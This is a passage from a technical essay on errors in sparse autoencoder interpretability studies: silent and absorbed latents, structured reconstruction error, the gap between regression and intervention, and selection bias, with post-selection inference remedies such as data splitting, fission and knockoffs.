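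Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) still use the original method in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*. They train crosscoders with the summed L1 penalty and use direction lengths to decide which latents are specific to a model. They conclude that supervised fine-tuning quickly adds many specialised features, whereas reinforcement learning changes the base model's features less. The same penalty applies to both kinds of training, so the contrast may hold even if many of the latents are not really model-specific. Their intervention experiments are less vulnerable to this error because they select latents by differences in activation instead of direction length. Latent Scaling could check the other results without retraining the crosscoders. Minder and colleagues say that running it takes about six hours on one H100 GPU for a crosscoder of their size.

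## Errors that remain after magnitudes are corrected

Correcting a latent's magnitude helps only if the latent fires when it should and its direction matches the feature. When either condition fails, an ablation can miss far more than the 10 to 25 per cent typical of shrinkage. These failures also occur in SAEs trained without an L1 penalty.

### Latents that stay silent

Multiplying magnitudes by a correction factor can't fix a latent that fails to fire, because its magnitude is zero. Bal measured how often this happens in the toy model from the refitting test, where the true features are known. The model represents 22 of its 32 features well and drops the rest. Bal audited two TopK SAEs trained on the model's activations, one with four active latents per input and a deliberately worse one with 13.

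Bal matched each of the 22 features to the latent with the most similar decoder direction, ignoring sign, and counted a feature as recovered if the cosine was at least 0.90. To test ablation, Bal presented the feature alone, set the latent to zero, and compared the fall in that feature's output with the average change in the other features' outputs. To test steering, Bal started from inputs without the feature and forced the latent on.

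In the better SAE, the median ablation moved the target output 169 times as much as the other outputs. But 2 of the 22 matched latents never fired when their feature was present, so ablating them did nothing, even though their directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9999 with the features. In the worse SAE, 17 of the 22 never fired.

The count of 17 overstates the problem. In the paper's abstract, Bal presents it as 77 per cent of the features that passed the 0.90 bar, but only one of the 17 matches passed, and the other 16 were too poor to count as recovered. Bal later retrained both SAEs with a deterministic procedure. The worse one recovered 18 of the 22 features, and 3 of those 18 had silent latents (4 of 19 on another build of the same software). The better one again had silent latents for 2 of 22. A rate of roughly 10 to 20 per cent among recovered features is therefore better supported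 than 77 per cent.

Bal also audited a public L1-trained SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts defined by hand-written prompts. The true directions are unknown, so Bal estimated them from the difference in average activation between prompts with and without each concept, and lowered the threshold to 0.5. Seven concepts met the threshold, and the latent for one of them never fired. The exact 95 per cent confidence interval for this proportion is from under 1 per cent to 58 per cent, so the result shows only that the problem can occur in a real model.

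### Silent under ablation, effective under steering

All five silent latents in the retrained SAEs on the reference build involved pairs of features that the toy model stores in opposite directions. In the better SAE, for example, one latent points along feature 1 and almost exactly away from feature 8. It fires whenever feature 1 is present. When feature 8 is present, the encoder's output is negative and the activation function sets it to zero.

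Ablating this latent therefore has no effect on feature 8. But forcing it to a negative value adds feature 8's direction, and this raised feature 8's output 310 times as much as the other features' outputs. The other four latents showed the same pattern, with steering ratios between 143 and 261. A researcher who ran only one of the two tests would conclude either that the latent had nothing to do with feature 8 (ablation) or that it was an excellent match (steering).

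The steering result confirms that the direction affects the output, but the encoder never produces a negative magnitude by itself. Bal concludes that the SAE learned one latent for both features. The matching rule would give the same result if a second latent pointed along feature 8 with a slightly lower cosine, so the match is worth repeating with the sign included.

Bal attributes most of the silent latents in the original, worse SAE to competition from latents with larger encoder outputs, which took the available places. One latent in the retrained version was so close to the cut-off that rounding differences between software builds determined whether it fired.

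Silent latents also occur in larger models. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write ten texts similar to ones on which a latent fires. A latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it fires. They tested a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B without an L1 penalty. Of 1,347 latents that scored highly for interpretability, 82 fired on half of the new texts or fewer, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer.

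Poorly written texts don't explain these failures. Human raters judged 79 per cent of a sample of the failed texts indistinguishable from a latent's real examples, compared with 83 per cent of the real examples themselves. The 6 per cent rate may not represent the whole SAE, because Tian and colleagues excluded rare latents and those that often failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples. Average sensitivity was lower in wider SAEs, so training a wider one doesn't solve the problem.

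### Absorption

One known cause of silent latents is absorption, in which a specific latent fires in place of a more general one on some of the inputs where the general one should fire. Tian and colleagues give the example of a "math" latent that fails to fire when an "algebra" latent does.

Training favours this because one active latent can then replace two. Suppose that every token about algebra contains a general mathematics feature and a specific algebra feature, with perpendicular directions and a strength of 5 each. With one latent for each feature, the SAE needs two active latents with a total magnitude of 10. If the algebra latent instead learns the direction halfway between the two, it can reconstruct the token by itself at a magnitude of 7.07. This lowers both an L1 penalty and a penalty on the number of active latents, and in a TopK SAE it frees a place for another latent.

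The mathematics latent then fires on geometry and calculus but not on algebra. Ablating it on an algebra prompt has no effect, even if the model is using the mathematics feature there. Ablating the algebra latent removes both features.

Refitting can't undo absorption. The algebra latent already reconstructs the token perfectly, so adding the mathematics latent to the support and refitting still gives it a magnitude of zero. Debiasing from those refitted magnitudes therefore would not reveal that the mathematics latent is missing. Bal notes that in earlier work on language models, changing an SAE's size or sparsity didn't resolve absorption either.

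### Interference and correlated features

Interference can make magnitudes too small even when training uses no sparsity penalty. Suppose a latent fires because its feature is present, at strength 2, on half of its active tokens, and because other features produce the same encoder output on the other half. If other latents already account for those other features, the correct magnitude is 2 on the first half and 0 on the second. Since the encoder output is the same on both halves, the latent must take a single value v. The average squared error is ½(2 − v)² + ½v², which is lowest at v = 1.

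The real firings therefore come out at half their true strength. Statisticians call this regression dilution, in which noise in a predictor pulls the fitted slope towards zero. The effect is worse for rare features if the number of false firings stays the same. With nine false firings for every real one, v falls to 0.2.

The diagnostic for an L1 penalty, the magnitude-weighted average of dⱼ·r, would not detect this error. The latent is 1 too low on the real tokens and 1 too high on the false ones, so the average is zero. A single multiplier can't correct the error, since training has already found the best one. Refitting on each token raises the real firings to 2 and lowers the false ones to 0 when the interfering features have active latents of their own. If those latents are missing from the support or the dictionary, the error remains.

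Correlated features can also tilt a latent's direction. *Feature Hedging* (2025) identifies correlated features as a problem for narrow SAEs, which have fewer latents than the model has features. Suppose features A and B have perpendicular directions, B appears on half of the tokens that contain A and never without A, and both have strength 5. If the SAE has only one latent for the pair and no offset, the direction that gives the lowest squared error lies 32 degrees from A towards B.

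On a token that contains only A, the least-squares magnitude of this latent is 4.25. Ablating it removes 3.6 of A's 5 units and also pushes x by 2.2 in the direction opposite to B, even though B is absent. Refitting the magnitude does not correct these errors, because 4.25 is already the best value for that direction.

If a latent's direction has a cosine of 0.9 with its feature, and nothing else is active, ablating the latent at its least-squares magnitude leaves 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent, of the feature behind. Ablating a latent that just passes Bal's threshold for recovery can therefore leave about as much of the feature behind as typical shrinkage does.

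Perfect reconstruction doesn't guarantee correct directions either. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that when activations vary along only one direction v, infinitely many TopK SAEs can reconstruct them exactly, and the active directions of one can be almost perpendicular to those of another. The proof uses pairs of latents that point at an angle θ from v on opposite sides, so their components perpendicular to v cancel when both fire.

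At θ = 80 degrees and strength 5, each latent has a magnitude of 14.4. Ablating one of them removes half of the strength along v and adds a sideways error of 14.2. An L1 penalty would discourage this solution, because the two magnitudes sum to 28.8, while a single latent along v needs a magnitude of only 5. A TopK SAE that can activate more latents than it needs does not penalize the larger sum. Removing the L1 penalty therefore fixes shrinkage but also removes a reason to prefer the simpler dictionary.

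### What the error term contains

Most interventions keep the error term, so any part of a feature that the SAE failed to reconstruct stays in the model's activation after ablation. This would hardly matter if the error term were random noise that later layers ignored.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that SAE reconstruction error is far from random. They studied Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, neither of which has an L1 penalty, and fitted a linear map from each activation x to its error term. On new tokens, the map explained between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance in the error term, depending on the SAE. A linear prediction of the error's squared length explained 70 to 95 per cent of its variance. Larger SAEs also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones.

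The error term has structure other than leftover shrinkage. Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10 per cent shorter than the activations x, but if the linear map were picking up only this shrinkage, its predictions of the error would point almost exactly along x. Their cosine with x was only about 0.5.

Engels and colleagues tested whether the model uses the error term by splitting the error into the part the linear map predicts and the remainder. They replaced activations in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with the SAE's reconstruction, then added back one part at a time. Each part recovered lost predictive accuracy roughly in proportion to its size, so the model depends on both.

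SAE errors affect a model's predictions about as much as other realistic changes of the same size, which is enough to affect an ablation study. An earlier result had suggested that the errors were unusually harmful, because replacing activations with reconstructions damaged GPT-2's predictions more than random changes of the same length did. Engels and colleagues report that this difference disappeared in follow-up work with a more realistic baseline, which shifted activations along the difference between two real ones.

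Better magnitudes remove little of an SAE's reconstruction error. When Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, which chooses new latents as well as new magnitudes, the unexplained variance fell by only 3 to 5 per cent. The part of the error that a linear map of the SAE's input couldn't predict hardly changed. In middle layers, that part also stayed about the same size as SAEs grew wider at a fixed L0.

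A more specialised dictionary can reduce the error. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares Gemma Scope with SAEs trained only on clinical text. The specialised SAEs left a smaller error term that was harder to predict linearly, which suggests they captured features Gemma Scope missed. For an ablation study on medical prompts, switching to such a dictionary could matter more than refitting the magnitudes of a general one. The comparison measures what the error term contains but doesn't test how switching dictionaries affects ablations.

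### From association to intervention

The largest discrepancy arises when researchers infer a latent's effect from correlations and never intervene. Guo and colleagues define the quantity that such an inference ought to match. Let F(x) be the model's output, here the log-probability of the right answer, and let Δ(x) be the edit. The attribution of the edit is

α = E[Δ(x) · ∇F(x)],

the average change in the output that the gradient predicts. The competing prediction, ρ, comes from the regression described earlier. It is the slope β times the average change that the edit makes to the activation's projection onto the latent's direction.

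Their non-identification result shows that activations and outputs alone don't generally determine α. Take the differences between all the activations in a data set, and suppose the average edit points at least partly outside the space they span. Choose a vector ζ perpendicular to that space and an observed activation x₁, and define a second function,

F′(x) = F(x) + ζ · (x − x₁).

F′ gives the same output as F on every observed activation, so every correlation, regression slope and significance test is the same. But the attribution of the edit changes by ζ times the average edit, and we can make it any number by varying ζ. Correcting the magnitudes doesn't help, because the corrected values come from the same activations.

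Guo and colleagues compared prompts only within groups that shared a task, an answer and a length. No group had more than eleven prompts, so the differences within a group spanned at most ten dimensions out of hundreds or thousands. Almost all of each steering edit lay outside that space (more than 99.9 per cent of its length for the median edit). A larger and more varied set of prompts would span more dimensions and weaken this objection.

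The regression can still be wrong when the data span every direction. The gap always splits into three terms:

ρ − α = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit-gradient covariance.

The table gives a small example of each, with the other two terms equal to zero.

| Term | Source of the gap | Example | ρ | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein residual | The slope across prompts differs from the average gradient | x is −1 or 1, F = x³, and the edit adds 1 | 1 | 3 |
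| Omitted-variable term | Something the edit leaves alone varies with the latent across prompts | Two coordinates are always equal, F is the second, and the edit adds 1 to the first | 1 | 0 |
| Edit-gradient covariance | The edit is larger where the model is more sensitive | x is 0 or 2 with equal probability, F = x²/4, and the edit sets x to 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

Ablation can produce the covariance term because its edit depends on how strongly the latent fires. A fixed steering edit can't.

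The last example also shows a limit of the attribution. Setting x to zero lowers F from 1 to 0 when x is 2 and does nothing when x is 0, so the true average effect is −0.5. The regression gives this value, but the gradient is off by a factor of two because the response is curved. An attribution only predicts the effect of an intervention, so confirming it requires running the intervention.

### The gap without an L1 penalty

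Guo and colleagues measured the gap in four models. The attribution column gives the median attribution size, as a percentage of the regression coefficient, for steering by one unit at the final token. The last two columns show, for each model, the earlier result on the signs of ablation effects.

| Model | L1 penalty on magnitudes? | Attribution / coefficient | Right sign, gradient | Right sign, regression |
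|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Yes | 4.6% | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma 2 2B | No | 3.2% | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | No | 2.8% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 3.2% | 97% | 35% |

The steering gap persists in all three SAEs without an L1 penalty and is smallest in the one with it. Shrinkage couldn't have caused the gap anyway, because both the coefficient and the attribution depend on the latent's direction and the model's activations, not on the SAE's activation magnitudes.

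The result also holds for other dictionaries. Guo and colleagues repeated the steering analysis for both Gemma models and Llama with a second SAE of a different width at the same layer. The median attribution was below 1 per cent of the coefficient with either SAE. This percentage is lower than in the table partly because they selected latents with large regression coefficients.

Noise in the coefficients doesn't explain the difference in size. Guo and colleagues simulated what noise alone would produce if the true coefficient equalled the attribution, and in every model all 20,000 simulated medians were above the observed one. The evidence about signs is weaker for steering. Noise alone could produce more sign disagreements than they observed, although 27 of the 141 cases where both quantities were clearly nonzero had opposite signs.

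The sign figures for ablation misleadingly make the regression look worse than chance, because Guo and colleagues count a prediction of zero as a wrong sign. This penalises the regression for every latent that fires only on earlier tokens. In the GPT-2 and Gemma models, about 30 to 37 per cent of the latent-task pairs had a meaningful attribution but a regression prediction of almost zero. In a further 11 to 24 per cent of pairs across all four models, the prediction and the attribution had opposite signs. Where the signs agreed, the regression typically overstated the attribution by a factor of 7.5 to 11.

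Averaging over all prompt tokens instead of reading only the last one nearly eliminated the zero predictions. But these regressions still overstated the attribution, typically by a factor of 3 to 18, and their predictions had a different sign from it in 16 to 54 per cent of cases.

This gap largely doesn't affect researchers who ablate or steer, because a real intervention measures the effect of its edit directly. The gradient takes less compute and only predicts that effect. For small steering edits the prediction was almost exact, with a median ratio of actual to predicted effect between 1.000 and 1.001. It was less accurate for ablation, where the correlation between predicted and actual effects within a task was above 0.94 for GPT-2 and Llama but only about 0.6 for the two Gemma models.

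Neither ablation nor the gradient estimate of its effect checks whether the edit was the right one. For example, ablating a silent latent has no effect, and the gradient correctly predicts zero. Interventions distinguish causation from association, but they don't remove the errors in magnitude, direction and firing.

### When to fix shrinkage first

These errors are hard to rank because the studies measure different things. Shrinkage of 10 to 25 per cent is a loss of length or magnitude, the audit results are counts of latents, and the regression gap is a ratio between two predictions. A simple example puts them on one scale.

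Suppose a feature has strength 5 on every test prompt and the output changes by 1 for each unit removed. Removing the feature would then change the output by 5. If the latent's activation is shrunk by 20 per cent, ablating the latent changes the output by 4. If the latent is also inactive on half of the prompts, the average change is 2, and refitting the magnitudes on the other half raises it only to 2.5. A regression that overstates the effect by a factor of 22, corresponding to the 4.6 per cent measured for GPT-2, would predict a change of 110.

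If a causal claim rests only on a correlation or regression, the researcher's priority is to run the intervention. If the latent often fails to fire where its feature should be present, the researcher needs to find out why before adjusting its magnitude. Bal recommends checking for missed firings first because the check takes only one pass through the encoder and would have detected every silent latent in the toy audit.

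Shrinkage is the first error to correct when the magnitudes come from an L1-trained SAE, the latent fires reliably on the test prompts, and the study already ablates or patches that latent. Correction is most urgent for weak latents, which can lose most of their magnitude. Strong latents lose proportionally little, and for them an imperfect direction or an incomplete dictionary is likely to matter more.

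## Choosing latents and testing them on the same data

If a researcher chooses a latent in advance, refitting can give an unbiased estimate of its magnitude, and ablation an unbiased estimate of its effect. But many studies measure a large number of latents and report the ones with the largest estimates. An estimate can be large because the true value is large or because chance pushed it up, and picking the largest favours both. The reported estimates are therefore too high on average, even if every estimate was unbiased before selection. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

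### The largest of a thousand effects

Suppose a researcher ablates 1,000 latents on a sample of prompts, and none has any average effect on the output. The estimated effects then differ from zero only because of noise. If the estimates are independent and normal, the largest averages 3.24 standard errors. An ordinary 95 per cent interval around an estimate of that size runs from 1.3 to 5.2 standard errors, which excludes zero.

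Using more prompts doesn't solve the problem. A hundred times as many would cut the standard error to a tenth, but the top latent's estimate would still average 3.24 of these smaller standard errors. Correlation between latents helps a little, because latents that fire together give similar estimates and so offer fewer separate chances of a large one.

Usually some of the effects are real. If the true effects vary across latents as much as the noise does, the largest estimate averages 4.6 standard errors, but only half of that is real, so testing the same latent again on new prompts would give about 2.3.

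Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated how often an ordinary 90 per cent interval contains the true value for the selected candidate. The interval contained it in under 1 per cent of data sets with no signal, 78 per cent with a medium signal and 89 per cent with a strong one. When one candidate's true value is far above the others, that candidate is selected regardless of the noise, so selection introduces almost no bias.

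The winner's curse inflates estimates, so it can partly hide shrinkage. Suppose that removing a latent completely would change the output by 1, but shrinkage makes every edit 20 per cent too small, so the ablation effect without noise would be 0.8. If the latent was selected partly because noise added 0.4 to its measured effect, its estimate is 1.2. When the output is linear, refitting the magnitudes on the same prompts correctly removes the shrinkage but also scales up the noise, which raises the estimate to 1.5, further from the true value of 1.

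The winner's curse here comes from noise in the choice of prompts. When Templeton and colleagues ablated every active latent on the prompt about Kobe Bryant, the latent with the largest measured effect did have the largest effect on that prompt, because a second run would give the same numbers. The winner's curse applies when someone uses such a ranking to say which latents matter for similar questions.

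### Hard thresholds trade shrinkage for overestimation

An SAE makes a similar selection on every token, because a latent fires only if the encoder's reading exceeds a threshold. Suppose a feature has strength 1 wherever it is present, and interference from other features adds normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. If the threshold is 1.2, the latent fires on 34 per cent of the tokens that contain the feature. Its magnitude on those tokens averages 1.53, because it fires only where interference adds more than 0.2.

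The table compares this hard threshold with an L1 penalty of the same size, λ = 1.2.

| True strength | Share of tokens on which the latent fires | Average magnitude when it fires, hard threshold | Average magnitude when it fires, L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 1.37 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 34% | 1.53 | 0.33 |
| 1.5 | 73% | 1.73 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 100% | 3.00 | 1.80 |

For an isolated latent, refitting an L1-trained SAE replaces the value in the last column with the value in the column before it. This fully corrects the magnitude of a strong latent, but at strength 1 it replaces a magnitude that is 0.67 too low with one that is 0.53 too high.

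This overestimate doesn't show up in the average of dⱼ·r, because the reading includes everything in x along the latent's direction. The reading is correct for x along that direction but too high for the feature itself. Ablating the latent at 1.53 removes the feature and, on average, 0.53 of other features' contributions.

Measuring a latent where it fires most strongly adds another selection effect. In the same example, the feature's strength is always 1, but the largest of 100 readings averages 2.3 and the largest of 1,000 averages 2.6. A steering strength of "ten times the maximum" therefore depends partly on how much text the researcher searched to find the maximum.

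### Three selections

A typical study involves three selections: training determines the dictionary, the SAE determines which latents are active on each token, and the researcher chooses which latents to report. Testing on new prompts does not correct for all three.

New prompts produce the same bias because the encoder selects again on every token. A larger sample would only estimate the 1.53 more precisely. Researchers can avoid the bias by choosing tokens by something other than whether the latent fired, such as whether the text mentions the concept. In the example above, averaging the debiased magnitude over all those tokens, including the ones where the latent doesn't fire, gives 1. This works if the researcher can recognise the feature in the text without using the latent, and if the interference averages zero on the chosen tokens.

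The bias from the researcher's choice of latents is the easiest to correct. If noise in one set of prompts helped a latent get chosen, an independent set won't repeat that noise.

An SAE's dictionary is fitted to its training text, so some latents may reflect chance patterns in that text, and reconstructions look better on it than on other text. Prompts from outside the training data test the dictionary fairly, but they don't show whether a second training run would have learned the same latents. A confidence interval from such a test applies only to the latent tested in that SAE, and a claim about SAEs in general needs several training runs.

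### Intervals conditional on what the lasso selected

When selection and testing must use the same data, one remedy is to work out how the selection distorts the estimate. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2013) did this for a lasso with a fixed penalty in *Exact post-selection inference, with application to the lasso*. They showed that the lasso selects a given set of predictors with given signs exactly when the response vector lies in a particular polyhedron. Within that polyhedron, and with the rest of the response held fixed, a refitted coefficient follows a normal distribution truncated at known limits. The confidence interval for the true coefficient contains every value under which the observed coefficient would not be extreme in that distribution.

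The same reasoning applies to the threshold example. If an estimate with a standard error of 0.5 comes out at 3, far above the cut-off of 1.2, the ordinary and conditional 95 per cent intervals are almost identical, at 2.02 to 3.98 and 2.01 to 3.98. If it comes out at 1.3, the ordinary interval is 0.32 to 2.28 and the conditional one is −7.9 to 2.0. An estimate that barely passes is compatible with almost any low true value, because a low true value could also produce such an estimate on the rare occasions when one passes. Neufeld and colleagues cite a proof that conditional intervals of this kind have infinite expected length.

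Lee and colleagues applied the method to a diabetes data set from which the lasso had selected four predictors. For the strong predictors, the conditional intervals matched ordinary ones. One of the four looked significant in an ordinary analysis but not after the correction.

The geometry carries over well to SAEs. With a ReLU or TopK encoder, the support depends only on comparisons between linear functions of x, so the activations with a given support form a region with flat faces. Magnitudes also can't be negative, which removes the need to combine regions for different signs, the step that takes the most computation in the general method. But the interval requires normal noise of known variance in x. The coding regression (A) has no such noise, for the same reasons that undermined the debiased lasso's interval there.

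The method suits the outcome regression (B) better, provided the researcher keeps exactly the latents the lasso selects. Dropping a latent because its top examples look uninteresting would change the selection in a way the formula doesn't account for.

### Intervals that allow for any choice

Berk, Brown and colleagues (2013), in *Valid post-selection inference*, widen the confidence intervals until all of them hold at once, for every coefficient in every model the researcher could have chosen. The guarantee then holds for any method of choosing, including looking at plots or changing one's mind afterwards, so the selection doesn't need to be described.

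There are many coefficients to cover because a predictor's coefficient depends on which others are in the model. With p predictors, there are up to p × 2^(p−1) coefficients, or about 10 million for p = 20. Limiting the size of the models considered reduces this number. Simulation can find the required width accurately for up to about 20 predictors, and general bounds exist for more. The width grows with p at a rate between √log p and √p, depending on how the predictors are correlated. *Evaluating methods for Lasso selective inference in biomedical research* (2020) reports that the method needs an independent estimate of the noise variance and exists only for continuous outcomes.

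A table of ablation effects is a simpler problem because each latent's effect is the same however many others the researcher reports. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, is enough. It replaces the usual 1.96 standard errors with 4.06 for 1,000 latents and 4.7 for 16,384. The intervals become a little more than twice as wide, so matching the original precision takes four to six times as many prompts.

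Such intervals contain the true value often enough overall, but less often when the wrong candidate is selected. Neufeld and colleagues simulated candidates of which only one had a real effect, at four standard errors. Bonferroni intervals with a nominal coverage of 90 per cent contained the selected candidate's true value 98 per cent of the time overall, but only 81 per cent of the time when that candidate had no effect. Ordinary intervals never contained the true value in that case. A researcher who picks the wrong latent is therefore more likely to get a misleading interval for it. Neufeld and colleagues prefer guarantees that hold for each possible selection, though they accept that methods with such guarantees can have almost no power.

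### When ordinary intervals are still valid

Zhao, Shojaie and Witten (2017), in *In Defense of the Indefensible*, prove that textbook least-squares intervals can work even when a lasso has selected the predictors using the same data. Under their conditions, the lasso selects the same set for almost any draw of the noise, so the selection doesn't bias the test.

The conditions require a penalty that is fixed in advance and slightly larger than the best one for prediction, and a gap between strong and weak coefficients so that few predictors lie near the selection threshold. In simulations with 100 predictors, one with a coefficient of 1 and four with coefficients of 0.1, ordinary 95 per cent intervals had coverage of 94 to 98 per cent when the penalty was set without using the response, and 91 to 97 per cent when it was chosen by cross-validation. Lee and colleagues' intervals were up to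 2.7 times as long as the ordinary ones when the signal was weakest.

These intervals cover the coefficient in the selected model, which can differ greatly from the one in the full model. Zhao and colleagues give an example with the same geometry as the earlier three-latent example. Two perpendicular predictors each have a coefficient of 1, and a third with no effect has a correlation of 0.6 with both. If the selected model contains only the second and third predictors, their coefficients are 0.44 and 0.94. A valid interval for the third would centre on 0.94, although that predictor has no effect. The intervals from Lee and colleagues and from Berk and colleagues also cover the coefficient in the selected model.

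Although an SAE's penalty is fixed before it sees a test prompt, a latent's strength varies from token to token and will always be near the threshold on some of them, so the argument does not justify ordinary confidence intervals for refitted magnitudes. It is more likely to hold for an outcome regression in which a few latents dominate. A researcher can check this by resampling the prompts and repeating the lasso. If the selected latents change between resamples, ordinary intervals are unreliable.

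### Splitting the prompts, or each measurement

Data splitting uses one part of the data to choose latents and an independent part to test them. Ordinary intervals on the second part are valid however the researcher used the first part to choose the latents, even if the choice was intuitive. The intervals are less precise because they use less data. In the diabetes example, holding back half the data made them longer by a factor of √2, compared with 1.36 for Berk and colleagues' method.

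*Data carving* avoids some of that loss by also using the information in the first part left over from selection. Neufeld and colleagues describe it as strictly more powerful than splitting, but it requires a conditional distribution like Lee and colleagues', and software for it is not readily available.

Data thinning and data fission split each measurement instead of dividing the sample. *Data fission* (Leiner, Duan and colleagues, 2021) describes the simplest case, in which an estimate Y is normal with a known standard error. The researcher draws artificial noise Z with mean zero and the same standard error, then forms Y + Z and Y − Z. These are independent, and each has the same expected value as Y but a standard error √2 times as large. The researcher chooses the latent with the largest Y + Z and tests it using its Y − Z. *Generalized Data Thinning Using Sufficient Statistics* (2023)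 shows that sample splitting is a special case of the same principle.

An ablation effect averaged over many prompts is approximately normally distributed, so this method could work for a table of effects. Because the ablations used the same prompts, the artificial noise must match the correlations between latents as well as their standard errors. A published table that lists only standard errors doesn't give enough information to generate that noise.

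Using the wrong variance makes the two parts dependent, which brings back some of the selection bias. *Practical limitations for real-life application of data fission and data thinning* (2024) stresses that the method needs this scale parameter for normal data. Yes-or-no outcomes are harder still because, as Neufeld and colleagues note, thinning cannot split a single yes-or-no result into two independent parts, and fission, which permits dependent parts, often makes the later inference difficult.

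### Knockoffs for SAE latents

A researcher who reports a hundred latents may care less about each one than about the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those reported. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) controls this rate with knockoffs, artificial variables that serve as a comparison group for the real latents.

The study used an SAE for layer 3 of Pythia-70M to compute latent magnitudes on 4,096 sentences from film reviews that people had labelled positive or negative. It kept the 512 of 32,768 latents with the highest average magnitude. It gave each one a knockoff, built to have the same correlations with the other latents but no information about the labels beyond what the real latents contain. A logistic regression with an L1 penalty then predicted the labels from all 1,024 variables. A latent's score was the absolute value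 of its coefficient minus the absolute value of its knockoff's coefficient.

If a latent adds no information about the label beyond what the other latents provide, it and its knockoff are interchangeable, so its score is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of large negative scores therefore estimates how many of the large positive scores belong to such latents. Enkhbayar set the target rate for these false discoveries at 10 per cent, which gave a cut-off of 0.158, with 129 latents at or above it. That cut-off meets the target only if at most 11 latents scored −0.158 or lower.

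The guarantee holds if the knockoffs match the latents' joint distribution, not just their averages and correlations. Enkhbayar generated them as if the latents were normally distributed, but sparse magnitudes are not. One of the ten highest-scoring latents fires on 5 per cent of sentences. If it always fires at the same strength, a normal variable with the same mean and variance is below zero 41 per cent of the time, while the latent is never negative and usually exactly zero. The latent and its knockoff are then not interchangeable, even if the latent is irrelevant. The true false discovery rate could still be near 10 per cent, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. Simulating labels that depend on a known set of latents, with the real magnitudes as predictors, would test whether the rate is near 10 per cent.

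Filtering by activity doesn't use the labels, so it doesn't favour latents that happen to fit them. But each test then measures whether a latent adds information beyond the other 511 selected, not beyond all 32,767 others in the full dictionary. A selected latent may only be a proxy for a more relevant one that fires too rarely to pass the filter. With an L1-trained SAE, shrinkage can also push weak latents out of the top 512.

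Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the examined latents carry relevant information and three quarters do not. The claim about the three quarters doesn't follow, because a latent can miss the cut-off for lack of data or because another latent carries the same information. The method also doesn't show that at most 13 of these 129 latents are false, because the 10 per cent limit applies to the average over repetitions, and the study used a single random seed.

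Above all, the finding is about association, as Enkhbayar acknowledges. The outcome was the label people gave a review, not anything Pythia did. Knockoffs also don't remove the winner's curse, because selecting the 129 coefficients with a cut-off still makes them larger on average. Knockoffs could supply a good shortlist of latents to ablate on new prompts.

### Why fresh prompts usually win, and when they don't

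Statisticians developed the conditional methods for data that are difficult or impossible to collect again, but a language model can run on another thousand prompts in minutes. Suppose a researcher ablates 1,000 latents on 500 prompts each, which takes 500,000 runs. Testing the ten largest effects on 2,000 new prompts each adds 20,000 runs, or 4 per cent, and halves the standard error of each estimate. The usual objection to splitting, that it wastes data, therefore matters little here. The new test also needs a correction for only ten comparisons instead of 1,000, so its intervals extend 2.8 standard errors on each side instead of 4.06.

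In their comparison of regression and intervention, Guo and colleagues chose latents on 7,063 prompts and made every gradient and intervention estimate on another 1,755. On the new prompts, sets of latents chosen by gradient attribution had larger average ablation effects, in absolute terms, than sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or regression coefficients. Because the effects were measured on separate prompts, noise in the prompts used for selection cannot explain this result.

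Splitting the data does little harm when the signal is strong, and it often confirms the first estimate. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), one latent distinguished two kinds of detector event with an AUROC of 0.832 on the data used to find it and 0.840 on held-out events. AUROC is the probability of ranking a random event of one kind above a random event of the other.

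*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) used 60 per cent of its data to train TopK SAEs on two Pythia models, another 20 per cent to choose latents and the remaining 20 per cent to test them. From each of four SAEs, it chose the 150 latents most strongly associated with a particular next token. A latent passed if ablating it harmed predictions of that token more than other predictions, by at least 1.96 standard errors. Of the 405 latents that could be tested against matched controls, 45 per cent passed, compared with 0.5 per cent of the controls. About 10 of the 405 would pass through noise alone, so most of the roughly 180 that passed probably have a real effect.

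The other 55 per cent are not necessarily false. Forcing a latent to activate where it was normally inactive supported 65 per cent of the full set. The ablation test's sensitivity could be confirmed in only two of the four SAEs.

Splitting can fail when tokens are rare. In the same study, 191 of the 600 selected latents were untestable because their token appeared too rarely in the final 20 per cent. Selecting on a ratio probably made this worse, since a few coincidences can produce a high ratio for a rare token. Leiner and colleagues recommend fission for such cases, because each rare observation then contributes to both selection and testing. A researcher could also search for more text that contains the token, but the result would describe that text and not the original population.

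Some data sets can't be enlarged. Basu and colleagues had 79 missed medical hazards, and splitting them in half would leave about 40 for testing. When each new case needs an expert's judgement, a conditional interval or carving may justify the extra work, particularly if a fixed rule selected the latents and the top ones were well ahead of the rest. If the selection was informal, a Bonferroni correction over every latent considered is safer.

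Test prompts also need to differ from the selection prompts in the way the claim is meant to generalize. If a thousand prompts fill in one template with different names, a random split puts the template in both halves, and a latent that responds to its wording will pass. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) runs two tests on latents chosen for their response to transformations of a prompt. One uses new examples of the transformations that guided the selection, and the other uses a type of transformation left out of the selection entirely. For a claim about a concept rather than a template, the split should likewise keep each template, topic or source document entirely on one side.

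A test set is valid for only one selection of latents. If a researcher sees a weak result, swaps in other latents and reruns the same prompts, those prompts have become selection data, and the next estimate requires new prompts.

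## Confidence statements for an intervention result

A model's activation on a fixed prompt isn't random, so an intervention result needs a confidence interval only when the researcher generalises from the tested prompts to others. The interval then refers to a population of prompts, and readers can't interpret it without knowing which population. A claim about SAEs in general also refers to the population of dictionaries that training could have produced.

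### Stating the estimand

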